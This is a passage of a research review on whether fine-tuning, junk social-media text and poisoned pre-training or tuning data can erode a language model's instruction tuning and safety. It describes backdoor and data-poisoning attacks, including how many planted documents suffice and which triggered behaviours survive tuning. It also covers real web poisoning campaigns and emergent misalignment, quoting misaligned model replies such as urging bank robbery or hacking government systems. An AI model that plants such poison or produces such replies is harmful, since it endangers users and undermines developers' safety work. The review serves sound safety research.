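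The general effect is not in doubt, and Morris wasn't the first to exploit it. Cooper describes earlier experiments in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles. The fine-tuning was meant to weaken the chatbot behaviour that normally stops the model from reproducing such text. OpenAI hasn't published ChatGPT's base model either, so the fine-tuned model can't be compared with it.

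A study of Llama 3.1 405B helps fill that gap, because Meta released both the base and the tuned version. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that the base model readily reproduced text from books, while the tuned version hardly did. When they fine-tuned the tuned version on novels by Haruki Murakami, it regained most of this recall, including for books by other authors. It also reproduced much of two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was all in English.

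How much of the books' text the model reproduced depends on the measure. Liu and colleagues' main score, which they also used for three commercial models, counts any match of five or more words between a book and 100 generated versions of each excerpt. Cooper argues that a five-word minimum is far too short, and that the plot summaries in the prompts may also reveal some of the wording. The detailed results support the first objection. In tests on authors outside the training set, runs of five to nine words made up 77% of the matched text, and runs of 50 words or more only 5.6%. Cooper still accepts the longest matches, some hundreds of words long, as genuine.

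Even a model that genuinely recalls memorised text has not necessarily reverted to base-model behaviour. The fine-tuned Llama was trained on requests to expand a plot summary into an excerpt of a given length, and it recited the books in response to such requests. It had therefore regained one behaviour of its base model while still following instructions. Similarly, Morris's three excerpts suggest that memorised text had survived in gpt-oss-20b, but they don't show how closely its other behaviour matched the base model's.

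Liu and colleagues' other comparison bears more directly on poisoned data. They fine-tuned their three main models on either Virginia Woolf's novels or simple machine-written stories, then tested recall of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf worked about as well as training on Murakami, while models trained on the machine-written stories recalled almost no long passages. The researchers conclude that the training text has to overlap with pre-training data, which almost certainly included Woolf. But Woolf's novels are also much closer in style to *The Handmaid's Tale* than the simple stories are, so that resemblance alone might explain the difference. Under either explanation, fine-tuning on just any text wasn't enough to make the models recall many long passages.

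### Reversals that use the real base

Formal tests of gpt-oss-20b-base are scarce. CodeSOTA's *gpt-oss-20b-base* lists eight scores from a Polish-language leaderboard, including an average of 48.9%, but none for the original gpt-oss-20b. Any comparison of the two models would also have to account for numerical precision, since OpenAI stores most of the original's weights at about four bits each and Morris released his at 16.

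Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to study tuned Qwen models next. That would be a stronger test, because Qwen's developers have published many of the matching base models. Nobody appears to have published a study that applies his method to such a model and measures how far the result is from the base model. Two studies have used a public base model to reverse tuning with other methods.

Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, replaced selected layers of tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with the same layers from their base models, without any training. The hybrids gave more varied answers in creative writing, open-ended questions and reasoning, with little loss of quality. They still behaved as assistants, even though the restored layers had exactly the base models' weights. This is almost the reverse of Morris's case, in which the output looked like a base model's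 but most of the weights were still the tuned ones.

The other study, *Representational Inertia (2026)*, left the weights unchanged. It ran text through the earlier version of a fine-tuned model, took the internal signals from an intermediate layer and fed them into the fine-tuned version at the same point. This could reverse the trained behaviour even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produced the response. Those layers could evidently still use signals from before the fine-tuning, which makes it easier to see how Morris could change so much by training so little. But this method requires the earlier model, which Morris didn't have.

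## Experiments with junk text

Morris used ordinary web pages, and the earlier experiments with news and Chinese text also used reasonably clean documents. If low quality alone can undo instruction tuning, junk text should change a tuned model more than clean text does. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) ran a test close to this one with posts from Twitter/X, and concluded that junk posts cause lasting cognitive decline in language models. A revision from October 2026 adds several controls and changes some of the scores.

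### Two definitions of junk

The researchers started with a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and sorted them using two definitions of junk. Under the first, engagement, junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, regardless of subject, while control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the second, semantic quality, GPT-4o-mini labelled posts as junk if they contained material such as conspiracy theories, clickbait or boasts about exotic holidays, and as high quality if they were accurate, educational or carefully reasoned. Its labels agreed with human judgements 76% of the time.

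Under both definitions, the junk and control sets had about 1.22 million tokens each, less than 1/800 of the news text that Jindal and colleagues used. Under the engagement definition, the same number of tokens must have come from at least 40,000 posts in the junk set but at most about 12,000 in the control set.

Xing and colleagues trained four tuned models to predict the next token in these posts, making three passes over them: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Thinking. They then tuned each model again on 5,000 requests and answers from Alpaca before testing it. The "Base" column in their tables refers to the tuned model not trained on the posts, and the study doesn't include a base model in the usual sense.

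### How much junk it takes

The table gives two of the scores for Llama. ARC-Challenge is a set of school science questions, which the model was prompted to answer by reasoning step by step in writing. In the other test, part of a set called RULER, the model has to identify the most common words in a long text.

| Share of junk in the posts | Written reasoning (engagement) | Common words (engagement) | Written reasoning (quality) | Common words (quality) |
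|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts | 77.2 | 91.8 | 77.2 | 91.8 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 76.6 | 96.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 96.0 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 77.3 | 97.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 67.7 | 68.2 |

Short, popular posts did the most damage, but a small share of them did almost none. Nearly half of the fall in written reasoning came as the share of junk rose from 80% to 100%. When junk was defined by quality, replacing a fifth of it with good posts prevented nearly all of the harm. Someone who wanted to damage a model this way would need junk to make up most of the new text. Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues report something similar for machine-written text in *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*. Accuracy fell consistently when they repeatedly continued a model's pre-training on data with a high share of such text, and curating the data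 reduced the effect.

Junk text did less damage to the other models than to Llama. Compared with training on the control posts, training only on junk as defined by engagement lowered written reasoning scores by 14.9 points in Llama, 6.7 in the smallest Qwen model, and 4.5 and 3.9 in the other two. The paper's most striking claim, that junk brings out "dark traits" such as psychopathy, depends even more on Llama. Its psychopathy score on a multiple-choice personality test was 75.7 after junk and 39.7 after control posts, while no Qwen model scored above 12.2 after the same junk. Llama scored 2.2 without training on any posts, so even the control posts had a large effect.

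The same is true of safety. GPT-4o rated the models' responses to harmful instructions on a scale up to 100, where higher means riskier. Llama scored 61.4 without the posts and 88.8 after training on short, popular ones. The control posts also raised its score, to 77.6 in the first results, on the project page *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* (2025), and to 68.0 in the revised paper. When posts were sorted by quality instead, good posts raised the score to 83.8 and junk posts to 84.4. This fits the earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

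The change from 77.6 to 68.0 also gives reason to doubt the precision of the scores. The scores for pure junk are identical in both versions, so either the control text or the runs that used it must have changed. For a half-and-half mixture, the score on RULER's variable-tracking task fell from 94.1 in the first version to 59.4 in the second. The paper reports one score per condition and no repeated runs, so small gaps between conditions may be due to chance.

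### Junk compared with clean web pages

The original control posts were unusual, since few people write long posts that nobody likes or answers. For the revised paper, Xing and colleagues also trained Llama on random posts and on C4, a collection of web pages. They kept the number of tokens, the training settings and the second tuning the same.

| Test | No posts | Web pages | Long, unpopular posts | Random posts | Short, popular posts |
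|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, no written reasoning | 47.5 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 42.3 | 41.6 |
| ARC-Challenge, written reasoning | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| RULER, all tasks | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| Risk score (higher is worse) | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on web pages damaged written reasoning and safety about half as much as training on junk, so any raw text might have caused that part of the harm. The type of text made a large difference on RULER, though, where scores fell by 3.6 points with web pages and 22.9 with junk.

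This comparison also bears on whether the junk pulled Llama toward its base model. Web pages resemble typical pre-training data more closely than viral posts do, so if the damage came mainly from a return to the base model, web pages should have caused at least as much as junk. They caused less on every test. The additional harm from junk therefore more likely came from something Llama learned from the posts. The argument isn't conclusive, because none of these tests measures distance from the base model.

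Training on random posts lowered the model's RULER score by about three-quarters as much as training on junk did. About half of the posts in the full collection have 30 tokens or fewer, but under 3% pass the popularity threshold. A developer who trained a model on scraped posts without choosing viral ones would therefore do much of the same harm.

### Do short posts just teach short answers?

Xing and colleagues call the main fault in the damaged models *thought-skipping*. They had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers on the written version of ARC-Challenge into five types of error. Three were kinds of thought-skipping: giving no reasoning, reasoning without a plan, and announcing a plan but leaving out some of its steps. The other two were faulty logic and factual errors. After training on junk, Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and about 375 of those answers contained no reasoning.

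A simple explanation for this is that a model trained on short posts learns to write short texts, and it makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its reasoning. The junk text had more than three times as many endings per token as the control text, so Llama got much more practice at stopping early. Shi and colleagues saw a similar collapse after training models on short answers.

Much of the evidence fits the explanation that junk text lowers scores by making the model write too little. Training on junk lowered Llama's ARC-Challenge score by 20 points when the model had to write out its reasoning, but by only about 6 on the ordinary version. The smaller loss is harder to explain by brevity, because the ordinary version, like MMLU, normally requires no writing.

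The researchers also tested length and popularity separately. Training on short posts gave a written-reasoning score of 65.2, compared with 75.2 for long posts. Training on popular posts of any length gave 54.1, compared with 70.7 for posts with no engagement. Popular posts therefore did more harm to reasoning than short ones, and they can't have been much shorter than unpopular posts, because popularity and length were only weakly related in this collection. Length had the larger effect on safety. Short posts raised the risk score by 28.6 points more than long posts did, whereas popular and unpopular posts differed by only 6.4 points.

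Training on posts selected only for shortness also produced fewer wrong answers without reasoning, about 120 out of 402. Selecting for popularity as well tripled that number, although the posts were short in both cases. But the classification covers only wrong answers. If the damaged model also skipped its reasoning on many questions it got right, the skipping may not have caused the errors.

It isn't clear what makes popular posts harmful. Repetition is an unlikely cause, because the control posts contained more exact duplicates than the junk posts (14% against 5%) and the variety of vocabulary was about the same. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the control posts, but the researchers treat this only as a possible cause. The junk posts' average toxicity was low, at 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this was not an experiment with hateful text.

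Xing and colleagues tried to test whether the problem was only one of format. They had the damaged Llama criticise its own answers and write new ones. It skipped fewer steps but made even more errors. When GPT-4o-mini provided the criticism instead, the damaged model improved over six rounds until it skipped steps about as rarely as the undamaged model. The first result suggests that more writing isn't enough to restore the model's reasoning. However, poor criticism can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer, and ruling that out would require putting an undamaged Llama through the same procedure. The second result is even harder to interpret, because GPT-4o-mini pointed out errors of fact and logic as well as missing steps.

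Brevity therefore explains much of the harm to written reasoning, but it does not explain the effect of popularity. The researchers also suggest "persistent representational drift", a lasting change in how the model represents information internally. They infer this from test scores and did not examine the model's internal signals.

### What the second tuning hides

According to the project page, every model was tuned again to make the answers consistent in format. That makes sense for a study of reasoning, but it removes most of the evidence about reversion. If the posts had turned Llama back into a model that continues text, the 5,000 requests and answers could have taught it to answer again before testing. The main results show the damage that remained after this second round of tuning.

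In one set of runs, the researchers also tested Llama before the second tuning. They used the engagement definition.

| Test | Original Llama | Control posts, before retuning | Control posts, after retuning | Junk posts, before retuning | Junk posts, after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.4 | 71.6 | 79.3 | 65.3 | 72.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 |
| RULER | 91.3 | 80.7 | 90.9 | 29.6 | 71.8 |

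Training on junk cut RULER scores by about 62 points, and retuning restored about 42 of those. Xing and colleagues conclude that junk does serious harm to instruction-following, which seems right, because RULER requires a model to carry out a request about a long text. But a model might well score badly because it had returned to text continuation and ignored the request, because it replied with a seven-word post, or because it had lost track of the beginning of the text. We can't tell which of these happened from the scores alone, and a sample of the replies would have been more informative.

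The quick recovery also doesn't show that the original tuning was still there, because the researchers didn't give Llama's base model the same training for comparison.

The second tuning alone seems to have lowered the ARC-Challenge score by nearly 6 points. The original Llama scored 53.2, while the comparison model in the main results, which had the second tuning but no posts, scored 47.5. Measured against the comparison model, the control posts did no lasting damage to this score, and the junk posts lowered it by about 7 points, rather than the 12 measured against the original Llama.

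One result looks more like reversion. Qwen3 4B Thinking, the only reasoning model of the four, improved on ARC-Easy from 68.1 to 79.6 after training on low-quality posts and to 80.6 after training on high-quality posts. Similar gains in the experiments with ordinary text were evidence of reversion, but here we don't know the base model's score. If the 68.1 was measured before the second tuning, the gain may also come from Alpaca, which would give a reasoning model practice at answering directly.

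### Attempts at repair

To test whether the damage could be reversed, the researchers increased the junk-trained Llama's second round of instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples. They also tried further training on up to 2.4 million tokens of web pages, or 1.2 million tokens of control posts, followed by instruction tuning. More instruction data helped more than either kind of raw text, but the best repaired models still scored below the undamaged one, by 17.3 points on written reasoning, 9 on the long-context tasks in RULER and 17.4 on safety. Junk training had lowered these scores by about 20, 23 and 27 points, so the long-context score recovered well and the written reasoning score hardly at all.

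The paper takes this as evidence that the damage is deeply internalised. Another possibility is that Alpaca was the wrong dataset for repairing it. The 50,000 examples contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, but averaged only about 117 tokens each, including the request. Tuning on such short examples would teach a model to answer, but not to write out long chains of reasoning. A model's own replies worked well in the replay experiments, so retuning the damaged Llama on replies from the original Llama, including worked solutions, would be a fairer test of whether the harm is permanent.

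The learning rate also mattered. After pure junk, Llama scored 87.6 on RULER at a tenth of the usual rate, 71.0 at the usual rate and 11.6 at ten times the usual rate. Even control posts brought the score down to 40.3 at the highest rate, so training too aggressively on decent text could do more harm than training on junk at a lower rate. Size gave only limited protection. A 70-billion-parameter Llama lost about 5 points on ARC-Challenge after junk, but there was no control run, so we don't know how much of that loss any text would have caused.

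### Crude answers to harmless questions

*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a much smaller experiment in which the low-quality text consisted of questions and answers. The author had Claude 4 Sonnet write 200 examples in which every answer was correct and harmless but involved excrement. In one, the assistant replies "Dog poo" when asked what one might find on a pavement. The author then fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano for three passes over the examples.

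The author tested whether this would cause emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning. He or she asked the model eight questions from the original research on that effect, 200 times each, and had another model rate the replies for harm and coherence. Most replies were fine, but a few were worse than crude. In some of these, the model said it wanted to hack into government systems or encouraged the user to mix cleaning products, which can release poisonous gas. A control model, trained on the same questions with normal answers, gave fewer harmful replies.

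The experiment took an afternoon, and the effect was small. Owain Evans, one of the researchers who discovered emergent misalignment, commented that even benign fine-tuning can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these questions. Comparison with the control model partly addresses that objection, but the control also had less to learn, since its loss started at about 3 nats, compared with 6 for the crude model, and both ended near 1. Zhang and colleagues later tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset and found none that improved broad alignment without a higher training loss. How much a model learns from its new data may therefore affect how badly it behaves, whatever the data contain. However, another forum user rewrote the crude answers in mystical language, for example describing a farmer spreading manure as consciousness fertilising itself. The starting loss was even higher,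 at about 7 nats, but the model became less misaligned than the one trained on the plain crude answers, which suggests that a high starting loss is not enough on its own to cause misalignment.

The choice of judge can also change the result. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, another forum post, reports that misalignment rates varied considerably with the instructions given to the judging model. For a model fine-tuned on fiction, one difference was whether replies counted as misaligned when they drifted into a story without answering the question. Such replies look a lot like text continuation, so a broad definition of misalignment could include some cases of reversion. The crude-text experiment is more likely to have missed cases of reversion, because its author discarded replies with a coherence score of 50 or less. These might have included replies that continued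 the question as a document instead of answering it.

Commenters proposed several explanations for the harmful answers. The one closest to reversion was that further training wears away safety tuning unless the new data support it. Others objected that nearly every fine-tuned model would then become misaligned, whereas the original research found no such effect after training on secure code. A second explanation was that fine-tuning selects one of the many characters a model can imitate, and that someone who answers "dog poo" is more likely to misbehave in other ways. A third was that crude talk is one of many things models learn to avoid, and that training can make all of them acceptable more easily than it can single out one. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers some support for this idea, because it found that models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data reach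 a general solution more efficiently than a narrow one.

One commenter argued that crude answers are better explained by a switch to a badly behaved chatbot than by reversion to the base model. Recent base models were trained on so many chatbot conversations that they can predict how an assistant normally talks, so on this view a change in the kind of assistant is the smallest change that would explain the answers. To support this, the commenter gave some of the same eight questions to DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, laid out as chats or as code that calls a chatbot. The base model usually answered like an ordinary, helpful assistant. For example, it recommended freelancing and online surveys when asked how to make a quick buck. Only one of roughly 30 replies was clearly sinister. These were casual tests of a different model, but they suggest that returning gpt-4.1-nano to its base wouldn't by itself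 make it express a wish to hack a government.

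## Poison planted before instruction tuning

Xing and colleagues trained Llama on junk posts after its instruction tuning. Text that outsiders plant on the web usually enters a model before tuning, so it can't undo the tuning. But it could still keep the model from learning to answer requests properly, or make it lose that ability more easily later. Most experiments have tested only whether one planted behaviour survives clean tuning.

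### What survives tuning

To study persistent pre-training poisoning, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch at five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1%, or 100 million, were poison. The researchers planted one of four kinds of behaviour, then tuned the models on clean supervised examples and clean preference data.

| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | Result after clean tuning |
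|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of replies |
| Repeating the prompt, which could leak private instructions | Yes | More leakage than a hand-written attack got from clean models, except at the smallest size |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe replies |
| Favouring one product, or stating a false fact | No | A consistent bias toward the planted answer |

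The one attack that failed had already failed before any safety training, so tuning didn't cause the failure. The models had never learned to comply coherently with harmful requests, and the trigger often made their output break down instead. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this behaviour needs more poison than the others because the model has to hold a sensible conversation.

Repeating the prompt looks the most like base-model behaviour, since untuned models often do it. But the attack worked better on larger models, and the researchers suggest this is because those models follow instructions better. If so, the planted behaviour depends on instruction tuning.

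When the trigger was absent, models poisoned to write gibberish wrote as fluently as clean ones. This is weak evidence that their instruction tuning was intact, because the test would not have caught a model that continued the prompt instead of answering it. The researchers counted a reply as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100 according to a separate Llama model, and ordinary documents score far lower.

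Hu and colleagues tested more directly how well a poisoned model carries out requests. Their poisoned 4-billion-parameter model got the first part of a requested computer command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for a clean model. The planted behaviour survived supervised, preference and reinforcement training, and was stronger in larger models. It rarely appeared before the supervised stage and emerged once the model had learned the chat format. The poisoned model could still learn from tuning, and the planted behaviour drew on what the model learned.

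### How many documents it takes

Zhang and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison. The gibberish attack still survived tuning when poison made up 0.001% of the text, or a million tokens, but they found no clear effect at a tenth of that amount. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, 0.001% would be 150 million tokens, which is a lot for one attacker to plant.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models more text, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. At every size, 250 documents were enough for the attack to work, but 100 were not. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The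 earlier results from Zhang and colleagues fit this pattern. Measured in tokens, the amount of poison that worked in their study equals about 600 of these documents, and the amount that failed equals about 60.

However, the largest model in these experiments was trained on 260 billion tokens, and current models are trained on roughly 20 to 200 times as many. The number of poisoned documents needed may stay constant at that scale, but the experiments didn't test this.

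These experiments also involved no instruction tuning. Souly and colleagues gave base models the openings of ordinary documents and compared the continuations with and without the trigger. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, when a rise of 50 is already noticeable. The base models continued text coherently without the trigger, so the backdoor disrupted base-model behaviour. A tuned assistant that responds to a trigger with random tokens therefore hasn't reverted to its base. Like model B in the earlier worked example, it has moved away from both its base and its tuning, although it still answers when the trigger is absent.

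A second experiment comes closer to what a hidden reversion might look like. The researchers resumed the pre-training of Pythia, an open base model with 6.9 billion parameters, and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German rather than produce noise. A backdoor that similarly switched an assistant to continuing text would cause real reversion while the trigger was present, but none of these studies included one.

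The German backdoor slowly weakened during at least 1,700 further steps of clean pre-training, and the rate varied with how the poison had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether either backdoor would survive realistic tuning.

### Poison without a trigger

A trigger protects a planted behaviour, because clean tuning data is unlikely to contain the trigger and so does little to train the behaviour away. Poison meant to stop a model from answering anyone would lack this protection, since every example in the tuning data would train the model to answer.

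*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder change without a trigger. The researchers planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the model gave the favourable statement the higher probability. The table shows the percentage-point rise over a clean model when poison made up 0.1% of the pre-training tokens.

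| Model size (parameters) | Rise before tuning | Rise after supervised tuning | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

The poison affected all the base models about equally, but supervised tuning removed most of the effect from the larger ones. The experiment used only three pairs of companies, so the small effects that remained in the largest models may be noise. Zhang and colleagues, however, found lasting bias in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so tuning doesn't reliably remove a planted opinion. But a habit of ignoring requests would conflict with all of the tuning, unlike an opinion about cars, which hardly conflicts with being an assistant.

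*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* comes closer to testing malicious text in bulk. The 2025 study mixed posts from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, into a clean collection of web pages. Base models trained on a larger share of these posts were more toxic. But when the researchers steered the models away from toxicity by adjusting their internal signals, the models trained on more toxic text became less toxic than the others. The proposed explanation is that a model with many examples of toxic language represents it more separately from everything else, which makes it easier to suppress. Steering is different from instruction tuning, and a model can give toxic replies without reverting to base-model behaviour, but the result counts against the idea that bad text in pre-training generally makes a model harder to correct.

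### The last text before tuning

Poison could also make instruction tuning easier to undo, even if the tuning appears to have worked. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) studied how the last text in pre-training affects what happens later, but its experiment used no poisoned text.

The researchers made six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a single kind of text: ordinary web pages, differently filtered web pages, discussions of how AI should behave, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft replies, along with criticism of them. All six copies then went through the same supervised tuning, which included examples of refusals.

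After that tuning, the copies scored within about one point of each other on instruction-following, refusals and general ability. The researchers then trained them on 60,000 general preference comparisons, which made all of them refuse fewer harmful requests. The refusal rate fell about 8 points less for the copy that had finished pre-training on safety text than for the one that had finished on web pages.

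| Test of refusals | Points lost after web text | Points lost after safety text |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe requests | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

Lu and colleagues gave two copies of a model the same safety text and filtered web pages in opposite orders. The average loss was about 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task gave a similar result. Both copies learned the task equally well, but the copy that saw the safety text last lost 6.1 points of refusals, while the other lost 16.9.

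Two tuned models can therefore pass the same tests and still differ in how much of their tuning survives the next round of training. The experiment doesn't show that an attacker could use bad text to cause a weakness that stays hidden until a customer fine-tunes the model. The safety text also gave protection compared with a copy that had no extra pre-training, which suggests that the safety text helped rather than that the web pages did harm.

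The result is also based on refusals, which are a poor guide to whether a model still answers requests. The protected model refused more harmless requests too, and a separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the models' output was. Lu and colleagues describe the effect as a broad tendency to refuse rather than better judgement about when to refuse.

For a full-sized model, the amount of text is a bigger obstacle. The same 500 million tokens reduced the loss by 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. The effect was clear only when the final text made up around 0.1% to 1% of the total. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that would be 15 to 150 billion tokens, all at the end of training. Someone who posts text on the web can't choose when in training it will be used.

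Timing may also matter less for other behaviours. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved or badly behaved AI at different stages. In base models, adding it late had the largest effect on misaligned answers, but tuned models showed no such clear trend. With the text about well-behaved AI, tuned models gave misaligned answers 13.2% of the time if it had been present throughout pre-training and 15.2% if it had been added only in the last 1%.

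### Poison on the open web

Some people are trying to feed bad text to AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project whose organisers reportedly work for major American AI companies. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), it supplies websites with text that looks like technical documentation and computer code but contains errors. Another tool, Nepenthes, is mainly meant to waste crawlers' resources. It produces endless linked pages of text that makes sense for a few words at a time but not as a whole. A Reddit community devoted to data poisoning had 46,000 followers by August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026).

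The best-documented effect of these campaigns is a false answer from a search engine. In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI-generated results stated that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, attributes the error partly to the Reddit community, where Vance's death from rabies was a running joke, and partly to the AI's poor handling of several sources. The false claim may never have entered any model's training data, because an AI search tool can summarise the pages it finds. The system still answered the question in the usual way, although its facts were wrong.

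Nobody outside the AI companies can easily tell how much of this text reaches a training set. As *Anti-AI in the Wild* points out, commercial crawlers' operators publish neither what they fetch nor what they keep. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances for one route, comments on web pages, by simulating it on pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13% of pages

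That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training collection. It's a high estimate because it assumes an attacker could comment on every page where the researchers detected a comment system, but some sites block automated posts. The planted comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, while the documents Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 pages with such comments would contain far less poisoned text than their 250 documents.

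Filters score whole documents, so a short poisoned comment on a good page can get through. Rewriting is a stronger defence against some kinds of poison. When Graf and colleagues had a model rewrite the text, as some developers do to clean training data, the signal from gibberish attacks disappeared, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. Rewriting therefore removes broken text, which might disrupt a model's behaviour, more easily than it removes plausible lies. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be easier targets than commercial chatbots, because they often have narrower datasets and fewer security checks.

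No deployed model is known to have gone back to continuing text because of poisoned pre-training data. Souly and colleagues state that they didn't demonstrate a complete attack, even one that only makes a model output gibberish. To cause general reversion, the poison would have to get past the filters and then outweigh the developer's tuning on ordinary requests. If it did, the model would fail basic pre-release tests because it wouldn't answer questions. A backdoor that switched the model to text continuation only after a trigger would be much harder to notice.

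## Malicious examples added during or after instruction tuning

Attackers can put malicious examples into the instruction-tuning data or into a later round of fine-tuning. These examples usually pair requests with bad answers, so they would likely teach a model to answer badly rather than to stop answering. Most experiments support this. Researchers disagree about emergent misalignment, which some see as a partial loss of tuning.

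### A phrase that cuts replies short

Wan and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 on T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They tuned the models on 756 kinds of task and tested them on 119 others. In 2 to 72 of the training tasks, they planted 5 to 20 examples whose input contained a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond". The planted answer was either a random token or the phrase itself.

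Planting the phrase as the answer did more damage. When the phrase appeared in a new task, scores fell by 39.3 points on average, compared with 20.0 points for random tokens. Oddly, the models often returned a single character or ended the reply at once instead of repeating the phrase as they had learned to do. Their replies averaged 2 characters, compared with 27 for a clean model. Without the phrase, the poisoned model scored 47.4 and the clean one 46.2.

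These models stopped being useful assistants whenever the phrase appeared, but they didn't revert to base-model behaviour. They wrote almost nothing, whereas a base model tends to keep writing.

Poisoning did much more damage when the planted examples covered more tasks. With the total fixed at 756 examples, poisoning only two tasks lowered scores by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points that a clean model lost when the phrase appeared. Spreading the examples over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. Evidently, a model must be trained on the failure in many tasks before it fails on tasks in general.

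Larger models resisted this attack slightly better, dropping 25.0 points at 11 billion parameters compared with 36.9 at 770 million. But they were easier to poison into judging any text containing the phrase as positive. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* also found larger models more susceptible, in tests of harmful behaviour on 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

### Weaker refusals

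Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, as described earlier. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that small amounts of data can be enough and that the effect also occurs with LoRA. They distinguish this loss of refusals from emergent misalignment. A model that has lost its refusals helps people who ask for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may give a harmful response to someone who asked for something else.

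A model that has lost its refusals answers more requests than before, so by that measure it has moved further from text continuation. Recent work mainly adds better ways to separate the two problems. Domingues and colleagues' benchmark reports refusals separately from bad answers. It counts refusing a dangerous request as good behaviour, but excludes refusals when testing truthfulness so that a model can't appear more honest just by declining to answer.

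### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. When they then asked the model about unrelated subjects, it sometimes told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humans. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) notes that matched control models did not show the effect.

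OpenAI researchers reproduced this with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each question, they generated a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each kind of answer in each field and tested it on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. Every set of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones.

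When a user who needed money quickly asked for ten ideas, the original GPT-4o began a numbered list with freelance work. After training on bad car advice, the model also began a numbered list, but its ideas were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The reply still addressed the request in the usual format. A model that had gone back to continuing text might instead have written more posts from people short of money. By this test, emergent misalignment is a change of persona rather than a reversion to base-model behaviour.

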